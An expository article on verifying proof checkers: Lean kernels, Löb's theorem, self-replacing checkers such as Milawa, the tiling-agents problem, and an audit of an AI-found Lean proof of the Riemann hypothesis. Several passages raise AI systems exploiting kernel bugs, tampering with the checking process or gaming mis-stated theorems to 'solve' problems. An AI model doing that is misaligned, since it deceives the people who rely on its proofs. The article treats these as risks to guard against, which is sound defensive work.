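A soundness bug in the official kernel would not affect con-leche directly, because con-leche does not call the official kernel when it checks a proof. The bug would matter only if it had let through a faulty proof of con-leche's correctness. For programming errors of the kind the correctness theorem is meant to exclude, three things must go wrong together before con-leche accepts a false theorem: con-leche's code has an error, the correctness proof has an invalid step where that error should have come to light, and the official kernel accepted that step because of its bug. If con-leche's code is right, con-leche is safe to use even if every kernel that checked its proof was broken.

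The old kernel also cannot pass a bug of its own on to the new one, because it only accepts or rejects proofs and does not write any of con-leche's code. But a compiler can insert a flaw into the programs it compiles, including the next version of itself, without leaving a trace in their source code, as Ken Thompson showed in a 1984 lecture. Lean's compiler produces the con-leche that people run, which is another reason to have con-ron.

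The correctness proof might itself exploit a kernel bug. An honest author would be unlikely to do this by accident, but Claude wrote this proof, and one reason for building con-leche was the fear that AI models might prefer exploiting a kernel bug to finding a real proof. Breitner calls that concern theoretical, and he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. This is somewhat reassuring, though an agent that did it well would be hard to notice.

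Checking the correctness proof with other kernels is a better safeguard. Anyone can export the proof and check it with nanoda, and a faulty step would then go undetected only if both kernels accepted it. Con-leche's acceptance of its own correctness proof is much weaker evidence, because a kernel that accepted everything would also accept that proof.

Another option is to verify a Lean kernel in a different proof assistant. Bresolin and Mamino note that someone could do this by formalising Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory, though they expect it to be hard work. Isabelle's kernel would then check the correctness proof. That kernel follows the LCF approach, implements a different logic and shares no code with Lean's. It also has none of Lean's built-in inductive types, where so many of the bugs were.

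## What a checker can prove about its replacement

Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, and people then decided to use con-leche. A system could also replace its checker automatically, by having the current checker examine a proof that the new one is safe and switching if the proof passes. Such a proof can show that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could have proved, but it cannot show that all those statements are true unless someone adds an assumption that the old system cannot prove. Two theorems of mathematical logic explain why.

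### A theory that describes its own proofs

Let T be a theory (a set of axioms and rules) that can express ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to number formulas and proofs, so that "p is a proof of φ" becomes a statement about two numbers. T can settle it for any particular p and φ by calculation. Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T". This is a statement about numbers too, so T can reason about it. Harrison lists three facts about □:

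1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. (Given the proof, T can check it by calculation.)
2. T proves that □φ and □(φ → ψ) together imply □ψ. (Two proofs can be joined into a longer one.)
3. T proves □φ → □□φ. (T can carry out the argument for fact 1 itself.)

In this notation, ¬□False means that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove ¬□False. By Löb's more general theorem, from 1955, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is False, since □False → False is another way to write ¬□False.

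The formula □φ → φ means that if T has a proof of φ, then φ is true. Logicians call these formulas, taken for every φ, the local reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only when T also proves φ itself, so the instances it can prove are useless.

Löb's proof resembles a joke proof that Santa Claus exists, which one of the referees of his paper suggested. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose it is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is just what the sentence says, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb replaced truth, which T cannot define for its own statements, with provability, which it can. Gödel's methods yield a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then:

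1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
2. T proves □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by facts 1 and 2.
3. T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by fact 2 again.
4. T proves □ψ → □φ, because fact 3 supplies □□ψ.
5. T proves □ψ → φ, because we supposed that it proves □φ → φ.
6. T proves ψ, which is equivalent to the line above.
7. T proves □ψ, by fact 1, and therefore φ, by line 5.

All this depends on the ordinary definition of a proof. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser used a different one, in which a proof p of φ counts only if no proof numbered p or lower proves ¬φ. If T is consistent, this excludes no proofs. But T can now prove that no proof of False counts. Some proof of ¬False exists in T, which rules out every proof of False with a higher number, and T can prove case by case that none of the finitely many lower numbers is a proof of False. The meaning of a claim that a system has proved its own consistency therefore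 depends on how the system defines a proof.

### Successors that add no theorems

Suppose the current checker accepts only proofs written out in full, and someone has written a new one that allows shortcuts. Before switching, the system requires a proof in T that

for all x and φ, if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then □φ

Later, the new checker accepts some x as a proof of φ. Its acceptance is the result of a finite calculation, so T can prove that it occurs, and therefore T proves □φ. If □φ is true, there is a full proof of φ, which the old checker would have accepted. The new checker makes proofs shorter without adding any theorems, so the switch is conservative.

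The argument holds only if a proof really exists whenever T proves that one does. The general form of this property, 1-consistency, requires that whenever T proves that some number passes a test a program can carry out, some number does pass it.

A consistent system can still switch to a new checker that accepts every statement. The example is again arithmetic with the added axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. This system proves that False has a proof, and hence that every statement does, so a checker that accepted every statement would meet the requirement.

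T cannot prove the proviso that it is 1-consistent. An inconsistent theory proves every claim, including false ones about which proofs exist, so 1-consistency implies consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem does not prevent the switch, because T only has to prove □φ, not □φ → φ. The system's switching rule then accepts φ as a theorem. Users who rely on this rule need grounds outside T for believing the proviso, but anyone who thinks T's axioms are true of the natural numbers already believes it.

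### An extensible verifier on paper

Davis and Schwartz (1977) designed a verifier around this idea. Users can add to its libraries of proved statements and inference rules. To add a rule, a user has to supply a "justifying sentence" and its proof. The sentence states that whenever the rule derives a conclusion from theorems of the current system, the conclusion is also a theorem of that system. Their example is a rule that accepts a routine algebraic identity in a single step. Its justification formalizes the usual proof that the algorithm for testing such identities is correct.

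They proved that this verifier is stable, meaning that every statement it accepts already had a proof in the original system, however many rules users add. The proof goes through the additions one at a time and needs the same proviso, which they call weak ω-consistency. They also showed that the system cannot prove this proviso. In 2008 someone asked on a mailing list for logicians when a prover may safely use a verified program as a rule of proof, and Davis referred them to this theorem in *mechanical theorem metachecking*.

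Davis and Schwartz defined the difficulty of a theorem as the length of the shortest input that makes the verifier accept it. New rules cannot make an unprovable statement provable, but Davis and Schwartz conjectured that they would make large classes of theorems far less difficult. Their evidence was an analogy with "cut-free" systems, where adding the missing cut rule can make proofs exponentially shorter. Harrison replied that nobody would base a general prover on a cut-free system. He also objected to counting steps without counting the computation inside each step. Neither side had measurements from a prover that had been extended this way several times.

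### Milawa

Jared Davis (not the Davis of the 1977 design) built the Milawa prover for his 2009 dissertation. Milawa is a simplified version of ACL2, the successor to NQTHM. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how Milawa replaces its own checker ten times.

Milawa's logic is about recursive functions, and the same definitions also run as programs in the language Lisp. The kernel has 1,700 lines, of which the first 800 are a checker that accepts only proofs written out in basic rules. The rest handles four commands. One checks a theorem, two introduce definitions, and the fourth, `switch`, installs a new checker. The kernel obeys `switch` only if it has already accepted a proof of the "fidelity claim" for the new checker:

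whenever the new checker accepts x, there is a proof of the same formula that the initial checker accepts

After that, the kernel runs the new checker as compiled code. It gives each definition to the logic and the Lisp system together, so the claim is about the function that will run. This answers Harrison's worry about the step from mathematical function to program.

A simple shortcut turns a proof of "A or B" into a proof of "B or A". Using only the basic rules, this takes two more steps. The first is "not A, or A", which the logic provides for any A. The second is the cut rule, which combines "A or B" with "not A, or C" to give "B or C"; with A in place of C, the result is "B or A". To verify the shortcut, Davis wrote a function that builds the longer proof, and proved that its output is always valid and has the right conclusion. The new checker never needs to run this function, because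 the fidelity claim requires only that a full proof exists.

Davis wanted a checker that could apply whole sequences of tactics as one step. A proof of its fidelity claim in basic rules would have been overwhelmingly large, so he reached that checker through intermediate levels. The initial checker, Level 1, checked the claim for Level 2, which adds 26 simple rules. Level 2 then checked the claim for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11. Even the proof for Level 2 took up 1.7 GB. At each level he had to choose rules that would greatly shorten later proofs but were simple enough for the current checker to verify.

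To show the effect, Davis and Myreen proved one theorem, about the correctness of Milawa's evaluator, at every level. The table gives some of the results, with proof size measured in conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

| Level | What it adds | Proof size (million conses) | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules only | Unfinished at over 25 GB | – | – |
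| 2 | Simple propositional rules | 8,289 | 6,238 s | 31,451 s |
| 4 | Support for clauses | 1,117 | 2,279 s | 2,816 s |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 768 s | 1,874 s |
| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 129 | 167 s | 440 s |
| 11 | All remaining tactics | 27 | 8 s | 163 s |

Checking the proof took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11. These are running times, so Harrison's objection to counting steps doesn't apply, but they don't show that Milawa outperforms an LCF system. Milawa has to store a whole proof before checking it, while an LCF system discards each step. Davis and Myreen also expect proofs in higher-order logic to be much shorter. The gains vary with the proof, and Level 5 took slightly longer than Level 4 to check this one.

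In the 1977 design, each justification refers to the system just before the change, whereas Milawa's fidelity claims at every level refer to the initial checker. To know what a Level 11 proof establishes, a reader therefore only has to understand the first 800 lines and the logic they implement.

The complete chain has 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, and the proof files take up 8.4 GB. But it still depends on the assumption that Milawa's logic never proves that a proof exists when none does. Milawa cannot prove this, so Davis and Myreen used HOL4, whose logic is stronger, to show that everything provable in Milawa's logic is true, including statements about proofs. They then showed that the kernel follows the logic, and that the fidelity claim is enough to make a switch safe.

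They also wrote a Lisp system called Jitawa to run the kernel, and verified its 8,200 machine instructions against a model of an x86 processor. The final theorem is that, for every possible input, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems. Jitawa processed the entire chain without an error, so the theorem does not hold merely because the program always stops with one. The run took five days, about eight times as long as on an ordinary Lisp system.

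The proof in HOL4 revealed no soundness bugs, but it did expose two small mistakes in the kernel that many careful readers had missed. Both were also in Davis's dissertation. Building and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. Users still have to trust HOL4, the processor model, the operating system and a few hundred lines of unverified code that start Jitawa and handle input and output.

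### Successors that prove more

A new checker may also use a stronger theory, one that proves everything T does and more. T cannot prove that the new theory is consistent, because T would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. The proof needs an assumption from outside T. When Harrison verified HOL Light, he proved HOL consistent in a version of HOL with an extra axiom. He used ordinary HOL only to prove the consistency of a version with one axiom removed. Con-leche's theorem assumes the consistency of a set theory for the same reason.

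One obvious extra assumption is that T is consistent. Adding this as an axiom gives a stronger theory T₁, adding the consistency of T₁ gives T₂, and so on. Combining the axioms of all the finite stages gives a single theory, stage ω, and the process can continue from there. Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939. Feferman's *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* took them much further in 1962 and introduced the term "reflection principle" for axioms that express trust in an earlier theory. Besides consistency and local reflection, it considered uniform reflection, which covers statements with a variable: for every n, if there is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n).

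Turing showed that if every number passes a test that a program can carry out, then the statement that they all pass has a proof at stage ω + 1, just after the first infinite stage. Feferman showed that with uniform reflection, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof at some stage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* explains the catch. Getting past the finite stages requires a program that lists them, and different programs can list the same stages. Turing chose a program that tests the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. While they pass, it lists T, T₁, T₂ and so on. If a number fails, it lists stage ω + 1 instead. Stage ω would then contain stage ω + 1, which has an axiom stating that stage ω is consistent. So stage ω would prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem would make it inconsistent. Stage ω + 1 can prove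 that a failure would have this result, and it has the axiom that stage ω is consistent, so it proves that no number fails.

But the program lists genuine stages only if no number fails, so anyone who wants to rely on the proof must first know that the statement is true. Feferman's theorem has the same circularity. We therefore cannot discover new truths just by repeatedly adding axioms that assert a system's consistency, because choosing the right stage becomes the hard part. Adding such an axiom can also produce a contradiction, as it does when the theory already proves that arithmetic is inconsistent.

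### An agent that builds another agent

Milawa's designers wrote the switching rule into its kernel. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked what happens when an AI agent has no special rule and must justify building a successor in the same way as any other action. According to LessWrong, an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

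Suppose an agent takes an action b only if T proves b → G, where G is the statement that its goal is achieved. It considers building a successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. The successor will face situations that the agent cannot foresee in detail, so the agent has to reason about it in general:

1. If the successor takes action b, then T proves b → G.
2. If T proves b → G, then b → G is true.
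3. So whatever the successor does, G will be achieved.

Line 1 follows from the successor's design. Line 2 is the local reflection principle for b → G. By Löb's theorem, T can prove line 2 only for actions it can already prove will achieve the goal. The agent would therefore have to check every action the successor might take, which defeats the purpose of building one. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even when the successor is an exact copy.

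One way to avoid this problem is to copy Milawa. The agent may build a successor if T proves that the successor will act only when T has a proof that the action is good, and that it will put the same restriction on its own successors. This requires no reflection principle. But the agent's reasoning then shows only that the successor will follow the agent's rules, not that it will achieve G, and the designers have to judge whether those rules are good. The restriction also means that all later generations must use T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted one test for every kind of action, partly because an agent can affect what other agents do without formally appointing a successor.

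Another way is to let each successor use a weaker theory. If T consists of a theory S plus the axiom that everything S proves is true, an agent using T can approve a successor that uses S. That successor can approve only an agent that uses a still weaker theory. With ten such theories, the line ends after ten generations, and each agent can prove less than the one before.

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, one of Candle's developers, found a way to keep the theory the same. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), they first obtained a reflection principle in HOL4 by assuming a large cardinal, much like the assumption behind Carneiro's model of Lean. With this assumption, they could construct a model of HOL inside HOL, in which every provable φ is true. For a given φ, their tool then proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside, so if φ is provable, it is true. This does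 not contradict Löb's theorem because the reflection principle depends on the large cardinal, which HOL cannot prove to exist.

That covers one replacement. A successor that is to approve its own successor needs the assumption too, and the model might not contain a large cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore extended the method using a technique called model polymorphism, in which proofs leave the number of large cardinals open. In outline, a program accepts a replacement q only with a proof that

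for every n, if there are n large cardinals, then q is safe through n further replacements

If there are n + 1 large cardinals, the largest provides a model that contains the other n. The theorem about the replacement q is true in that model, so q is safe there through n replacements. Because this is a statement about a concrete program, it also holds outside the model. The program that accepted q is therefore safe through n + 1 replacements, provided it behaves safely until it hands over. With no large cardinals, the claim covers no replacements, and only the program's own behaviour matters. HOL can carry out this argument for every n, which proves the same statement about the original program that the program requires of q. Each generation can therefore use the full theory and apply the same test.

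Anyone who wants the program to be safe through any number of replacements has to assume, for every n, that there are n large cardinals. Many set theorists would accept this assumption, but people still have to make it for the system. The tool also has to connect the inner and outer meanings of each statement, which takes extra work for every new type and constant.

A more basic objection is that an agent in the real world will rarely be able to prove that an action achieves its goal. It has to work with probabilities, which neither the agent of 2013 nor model polymorphism provides for. Both also take the definition of the goal, or of "safe", as given, so if the definition is wrong, every generation will preserve the mistake.

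It is also unclear how often an AI system would need to replace the logic by which it judges its successors. Designers could keep that logic fixed and let the system improve everything else. Defenders of the research reply that a system that rewrites itself many times needs more confidence in each change than informal reasoning can give. That is a good reason to require proofs, but a fixed logic can check them too. Milawa, for example, went from accepting proof steps that use basic rules to accepting steps that use whole tactics, without changing its logic.

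The restriction matters little, at least for mathematics. Davis and Schwartz observed that the usual axioms of set theory cover almost everything working mathematicians want to prove. Mathematicians using a checker built on those axioms would therefore gain much more from a faster successor than from one with stronger axioms.

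## Checking a finished proof: the Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. By the next afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it as correct.

They could do this so quickly because an auditor doesn't have to follow the argument. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted on a blog for mathematicians eight days before the release, lists four questions to settle before trusting a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The communities answered them one by one.

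| Question | Main tools | What they rule out | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | A reader who knows Lean and the subject | A theorem about something else | Mistakes the reader overlooks |
| Does the code compile? | `lake build`, in a sandbox | Missing files and errors that Lean reports | Gaps, extra axioms, theorems the kernel never saw |
| Does it prove that statement? | `#print axioms`, Comparator, con-leche's compare mode | Hidden assumptions and altered definitions | A mistake in the statement used for comparison |
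| Is the proof valid? | `lake check` and external checkers | Invalid steps, unless every checker misses them | Errors that all the checkers share, and flaws in the logic |

### Reading the statement

The zeta function starts out as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, for complex numbers s with real part above 1. It extends in exactly one smooth way to every complex number except 1, and its zeros govern how the primes are distributed. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib's definition amounts to this:

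for every complex s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, call the history of the condition s ≠ 1 somewhat embarrassing. Zeta is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns "junk values" in such cases. For example, it sets 1/0 to 0. When David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the hypothesis, it lacked the condition. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that nobody knew the junk value of ζ(1). If it were 0, then s = 1 would be a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be false even if the hypothesis itself is true.

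Loeffler and Stoll replied by calculating the value their construction gives zeta at s = 1. The construction subtracts 1/(1 − s), which becomes 1/0 at that point, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. The remaining terms equal (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. They proved in Lean that this value is not zero, so the first version had been equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, but only by luck. They warned that an AI prover might exploit such an oversight to "solve" a famous problem in an uninteresting corner case.

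Alpöge's release proves five theorems, whose statements and definitions fit in about twenty lines. Two are versions of the Riemann hypothesis, and three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that describe primes in arithmetic progressions. The definitions behind those three came with the release and had not had years of scrutiny in Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the statements by removing their conditions. Two of the theorems cover only zeros whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they also covered real part 0, they would be false, because some L-functions have zeros there.

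Other theorems need much more reading. According to the Xena post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom proved a statement of the classification of finite simple groups that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. This makes sense, since defining a group wrongly would probably leave the intended group off the list and make the theorem false.

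### How statements go wrong

A small slip in stating a theorem can change its meaning. The post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a definition, because a definition only has to type-check.

That slip would at least have stopped anyone from proving the theorem. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are harder to notice. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a problem that asks for an inequality and for when its two sides are equal, but the Lean version contains only the inequality. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of formal statements of open problems, mentions that subtraction can also cause errors, because 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers in Lean.

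AI translators often make such mistakes. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of an AI system's formal statements had changed in meaning. A translation can change the meaning by dropping a condition. For example, a continuous function on a nonempty compact set has a maximum, but the formal statement might leave out "nonempty", which would make it false.

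Asking the AI to review its own work may not help. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the theory of machine learning, reports three false statements that went undetected through several rounds of AI review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. If a proof keeps failing, the statement is worth rechecking.

A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than people assume. In October, OpenAI released 290 papers accompanied by Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Artificial Wasteland found the same problem when it applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint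 Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file, but that 13 sentences on the site had claimed more than the files proved.

### Compiling the code

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a Lean project records exactly which versions of Lean and its libraries it uses, so that other people can compile the same code. Compiling runs any metaprograms in the project, which could delete files, so the auditor should do it in a sandbox. Large projects also need powerful computers. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

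*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) is a public log at MIT of checks that Sutherland ran with Claude Code. All 175,187 modules had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, which ruled out an altered Mathlib that defined zeta differently.

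Successful compilation still proves little by itself, since unfinished proofs and theorems that bypassed the kernel compile too.

### Matching theorem and statement

Next, a quick check with `#print axioms` listed only Lean's three standard axioms for each of the five theorems, so their proofs contained no recorded gaps and no calls to `native_decide`. Auditors should note the Lean version they use, because the list can change between versions even if the theorem stays the same. *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem that uses two of the standard axioms in version 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0, because Lean found a different library proof for one step.

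But `#print axioms` runs in the same process as the author's code, which might have tampered with it. It also doesn't show whether the name `RiemannHypothesis` still refers to Mathlib's definition. Comparator addresses both problems. The auditor writes a "challenge" file that imports only trusted libraries and states the theorem without a proof. A short configuration file, like the example on Reservoir, Lean's package index, names the theorems to compare and the axioms to allow. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as text. Outside the sandbox, where the author's code can't interfere, it compares the submitted theorem with the one in the challenge and has one or more kernels check the proof.

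Community members published a challenge file for the five theorems, and Sutherland's export of it had the same cryptographic hash as theirs. Con-leche's compare mode, which does the same matching with independently written code, confirmed all five theorems that evening. Comparator had also passed the statements and axioms by then, but its kernels were still checking the proof.

According to the Lean Language Reference, users of Comparator still have to trust the sandbox, Comparator's own code, Lean's logic, and the challenge file, and to assume that the kernels don't all share an error.

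### Rechecking the proof

Replaying a project's compiled files through the kernel catches theorems that bypassed the kernel the first time, but it doesn't catch malformed data like that in Hanson's exploit. An exported proof is safer because it is plain text that contains nothing executable, and checkers written in any language can read it. The export of Alpöge's proof is 61.6 GB.

The log's last entry for 20 November, at 22:05 UTC, gives these results:

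| Checker | Input | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Finished around 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | Export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted all modules, five after a change of settings | Finished around 21:55 UTC |
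| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Export | Declined | – |
| Official kernel | Export | Still running | – |

The proof uses one reflexive inductive type, in which a constructor takes a function that returns elements of the type being defined. An example of such a type is a tree whose nodes have a branch for every natural number. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron did not support the type used in the proof, so they declined the proof and stopped with an exit code that means "unsupported". An audit script that treated every nonzero exit code as a rejection would have wrongly reported that they rejected the proof.

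Lean4lean did not finish checking five modules because calculations with `decide +kernel` exceeded its default step limit. All five passed after Sutherland raised the limit, and a higher limit does not make an invalid step valid. The copy of lean4lean shipped with Lean 4.36.0 could not check the proof because it could not read the core library of Lean 4.33, the version the proof was built on.

`lake check` is the simplest option for checking one's own project. According to de Moura, it exports the project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox, and `--paranoid` adds the other kernels. The command checks whatever theorems the project contains, so Comparator is better for somebody else's proof. Size is becoming a problem for both. Sutherland recommends about 100 GB of memory for repeating the Comparator run. De Moura mentions a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and says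 the current method does not scale that far. He wants a binary export format and checkers that can recheck only what has changed.

### After the first day

When Sutherland updated his page that evening, two independent kernels had accepted the whole export. The official kernel had accepted the compiled files but had not yet finished checking the export. The Lean and Mathlib communities issued their certificate at 13:55 UTC on 21 November. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file, Comparator had confirmed the statement, and both the official kernel and con-ron had accepted the export. The con-ron version was presumably newer than the one that had declined it.

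Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, completed his own checks the same day. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Comparator's paranoid mode accepted this version the next day after five hours, using two versions of the official kernel and the four other checkers. His cluster did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

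The two proofs state their theorems in the same words but use different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions matched but some of the definitions they depend on did not, and nobody had formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. Strictly speaking, a reviewer therefore has to read the definitions separately for each proof.

Even a proof that passes every checker relies on Lean's logic, but for the Riemann hypothesis it is enough to assume that this logic is consistent. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every whole number passes a test that a program can carry out. If the hypothesis were false, some number would fail the test, and that failure would give a Lean proof that contradicts Alpöge's, so Lean's logic would be inconsistent. Bresolin and Mamino's theorem also implies that the hypothesis can be proved in set theory with inaccessible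 cardinals, but checking the proof does not show whether the argument needs those cardinals.

### Papers that accompany a Lean proof

An audit of this kind covers the Lean proof, not any paper published with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it is weaker. Both arguments sum an infinite series, but the Lean version makes the terms shrink faster than necessary, which requires the extra derivative. A second estimate differs in both the bound and the method of proof.

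Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean has not checked the paper's argument, though they accept that it shows the theorem to be correct and do not claim that the paper contains an error. An AI system that only has to produce code that compiles may silently repair a mistake in the written proof. To illustrate this, they gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors.

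A difference of one derivative is minor, and a person formalising the paper might also have settled for a weaker but sufficient lemma. But mathematicians who want to cite the stronger lemma would have to check it themselves. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program ever stops. That result concerns all possible texts, so people can still check twenty particular lines.

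Alpöge's Lean proof had little written explanation to compare it with. His announcement was four pages long, and other people began to reconstruct the argument from the Lean files. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, with links to the source code. Rubinstein used several AI systems to write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The 22 November version reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other claims and does not fully prove any of them.

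## When an AI system extends its own verifier

Alpöge used Claude to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude also wrote con-leche, one of the kernels that accepted the proof, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks for the audit. The result still wasn't circular, because the Lean and Mathlib communities had used a statement that experts had vetted, and kernels that Claude had not written also accepted the proof.

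An AI system could propose a change to the checker that verifies its own proofs. It might do so for the same reasons a human developer would, such as to shorten proofs or speed up checking. People have little experience with such proposals from AI systems, but they have decades of experience with similar proposals from each other, which they can use to decide what to ask for.

### Sorting the proposals

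The rules in this table are inferences from how people treat tactics, procedures and kernels today. No proof assistant enforces them as a set.

| Proposal | What the system must prove | What a person must read | What must stay out of the system's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tactic | Nothing in advance | The statements of the theorems it proves | The kernel and the process it runs in |
| Verified procedure that the kernel evaluates | That its positive answers are right | The statements of the theorems it proves | The kernel and the process it runs in |
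| Faster evaluator | That it gives the results the old rules would give | The proof's description of the language or machine, and any code the proof leaves out | The compiler, runtime and libraries |
| Replacement kernel | That everything it accepts is true, or that the old kernel could have proved it | That theorem, its assumptions and every definition it uses | The old kernel, the theorem's statement and the decision to switch |
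| New axiom | That it adds no new contradiction, or that it has a model under a stated assumption | The axiom and the assumption | The list of permitted axioms |

Nobody has to read the code of a new tactic, however strange, as long as the tactic can't interfere with the kernel. De Moura therefore wants the kernel to check proofs in a separate process. An AI system that could write to that process's memory could get a false theorem accepted without a soundness bug in the kernel.

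A proof that a faster evaluator is correct has to cover the code that will run. Trail of Bits examined a string function that had a sensible definition but a faulty compiled version, so a proof about the definition alone would have missed the error. The proof for Candle's compute rule extends to machine code. Lean has nothing comparable yet, and de Moura lists verifying parts of its compiler as future work.

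An axiom is the hardest change to justify, because the current logic cannot prove that it will remain consistent once the axiom is added. The logic can sometimes prove that the axiom adds no contradiction unless there was one already, as Gödel did for the axiom of choice in set theory. By the theorem of Bresolin and Mamino, an axiom that lets Lean prove a new statement about numbers goes beyond the set theory behind Carneiro's model, so somebody has to decide whether to believe the axiom.

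### One proposal from submission to acceptance

Comparator can already handle some of these proposals, because a challenge file can leave gaps for definitions as well as proofs. In an example from de Moura's slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the file declares a number called `large` without a value and states without proof that 37 < `large`. A submission that sets `large` to 38 and proves the inequality passes.

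A person could test a new checker in the same way. Suppose an AI system proposes to extend the evenness checker to powers, so that it can recognise 10²⁰ as even without multiplying it out. A reviewer adds an expression `pow e n` to the data type and defines its meaning as the nth power of the meaning of e. She then writes the theorem

for every e, `check e` = true exactly when `meaning e` is even

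and leaves both `check` and the proof for the system to fill in. The words "exactly when" exclude a function that always returns false.

The system submits the three old equations and a new one:

check (pow e n) = check e

This looks right, since the powers of 10 are even. But the proof has to cover every n, and 10⁰ is 1. Here `check` returns true, so the theorem would require 1 to be even. No valid proof exists, and Comparator refuses whatever the system sends. The system tries again with

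check (pow e n) = check e and n ≠ 0

If n is 0, the power is 1 and `check` correctly returns false. Otherwise the power is even exactly when e is even. The kernel now accepts the proof, and the reviewer installs the new checker.

Suppose instead that the reviewer had let the system write `meaning` as well. The system could have kept the faulty equation and defined the meaning of `pow e 0` as the meaning of e, which would have made the theorem true and the proof valid. This would do little harm in a verified procedure. If somebody used the procedure to prove that 10⁰ is even, the kernel would compare the meaning, 10, with the number in the goal, 1, and reject the proof.

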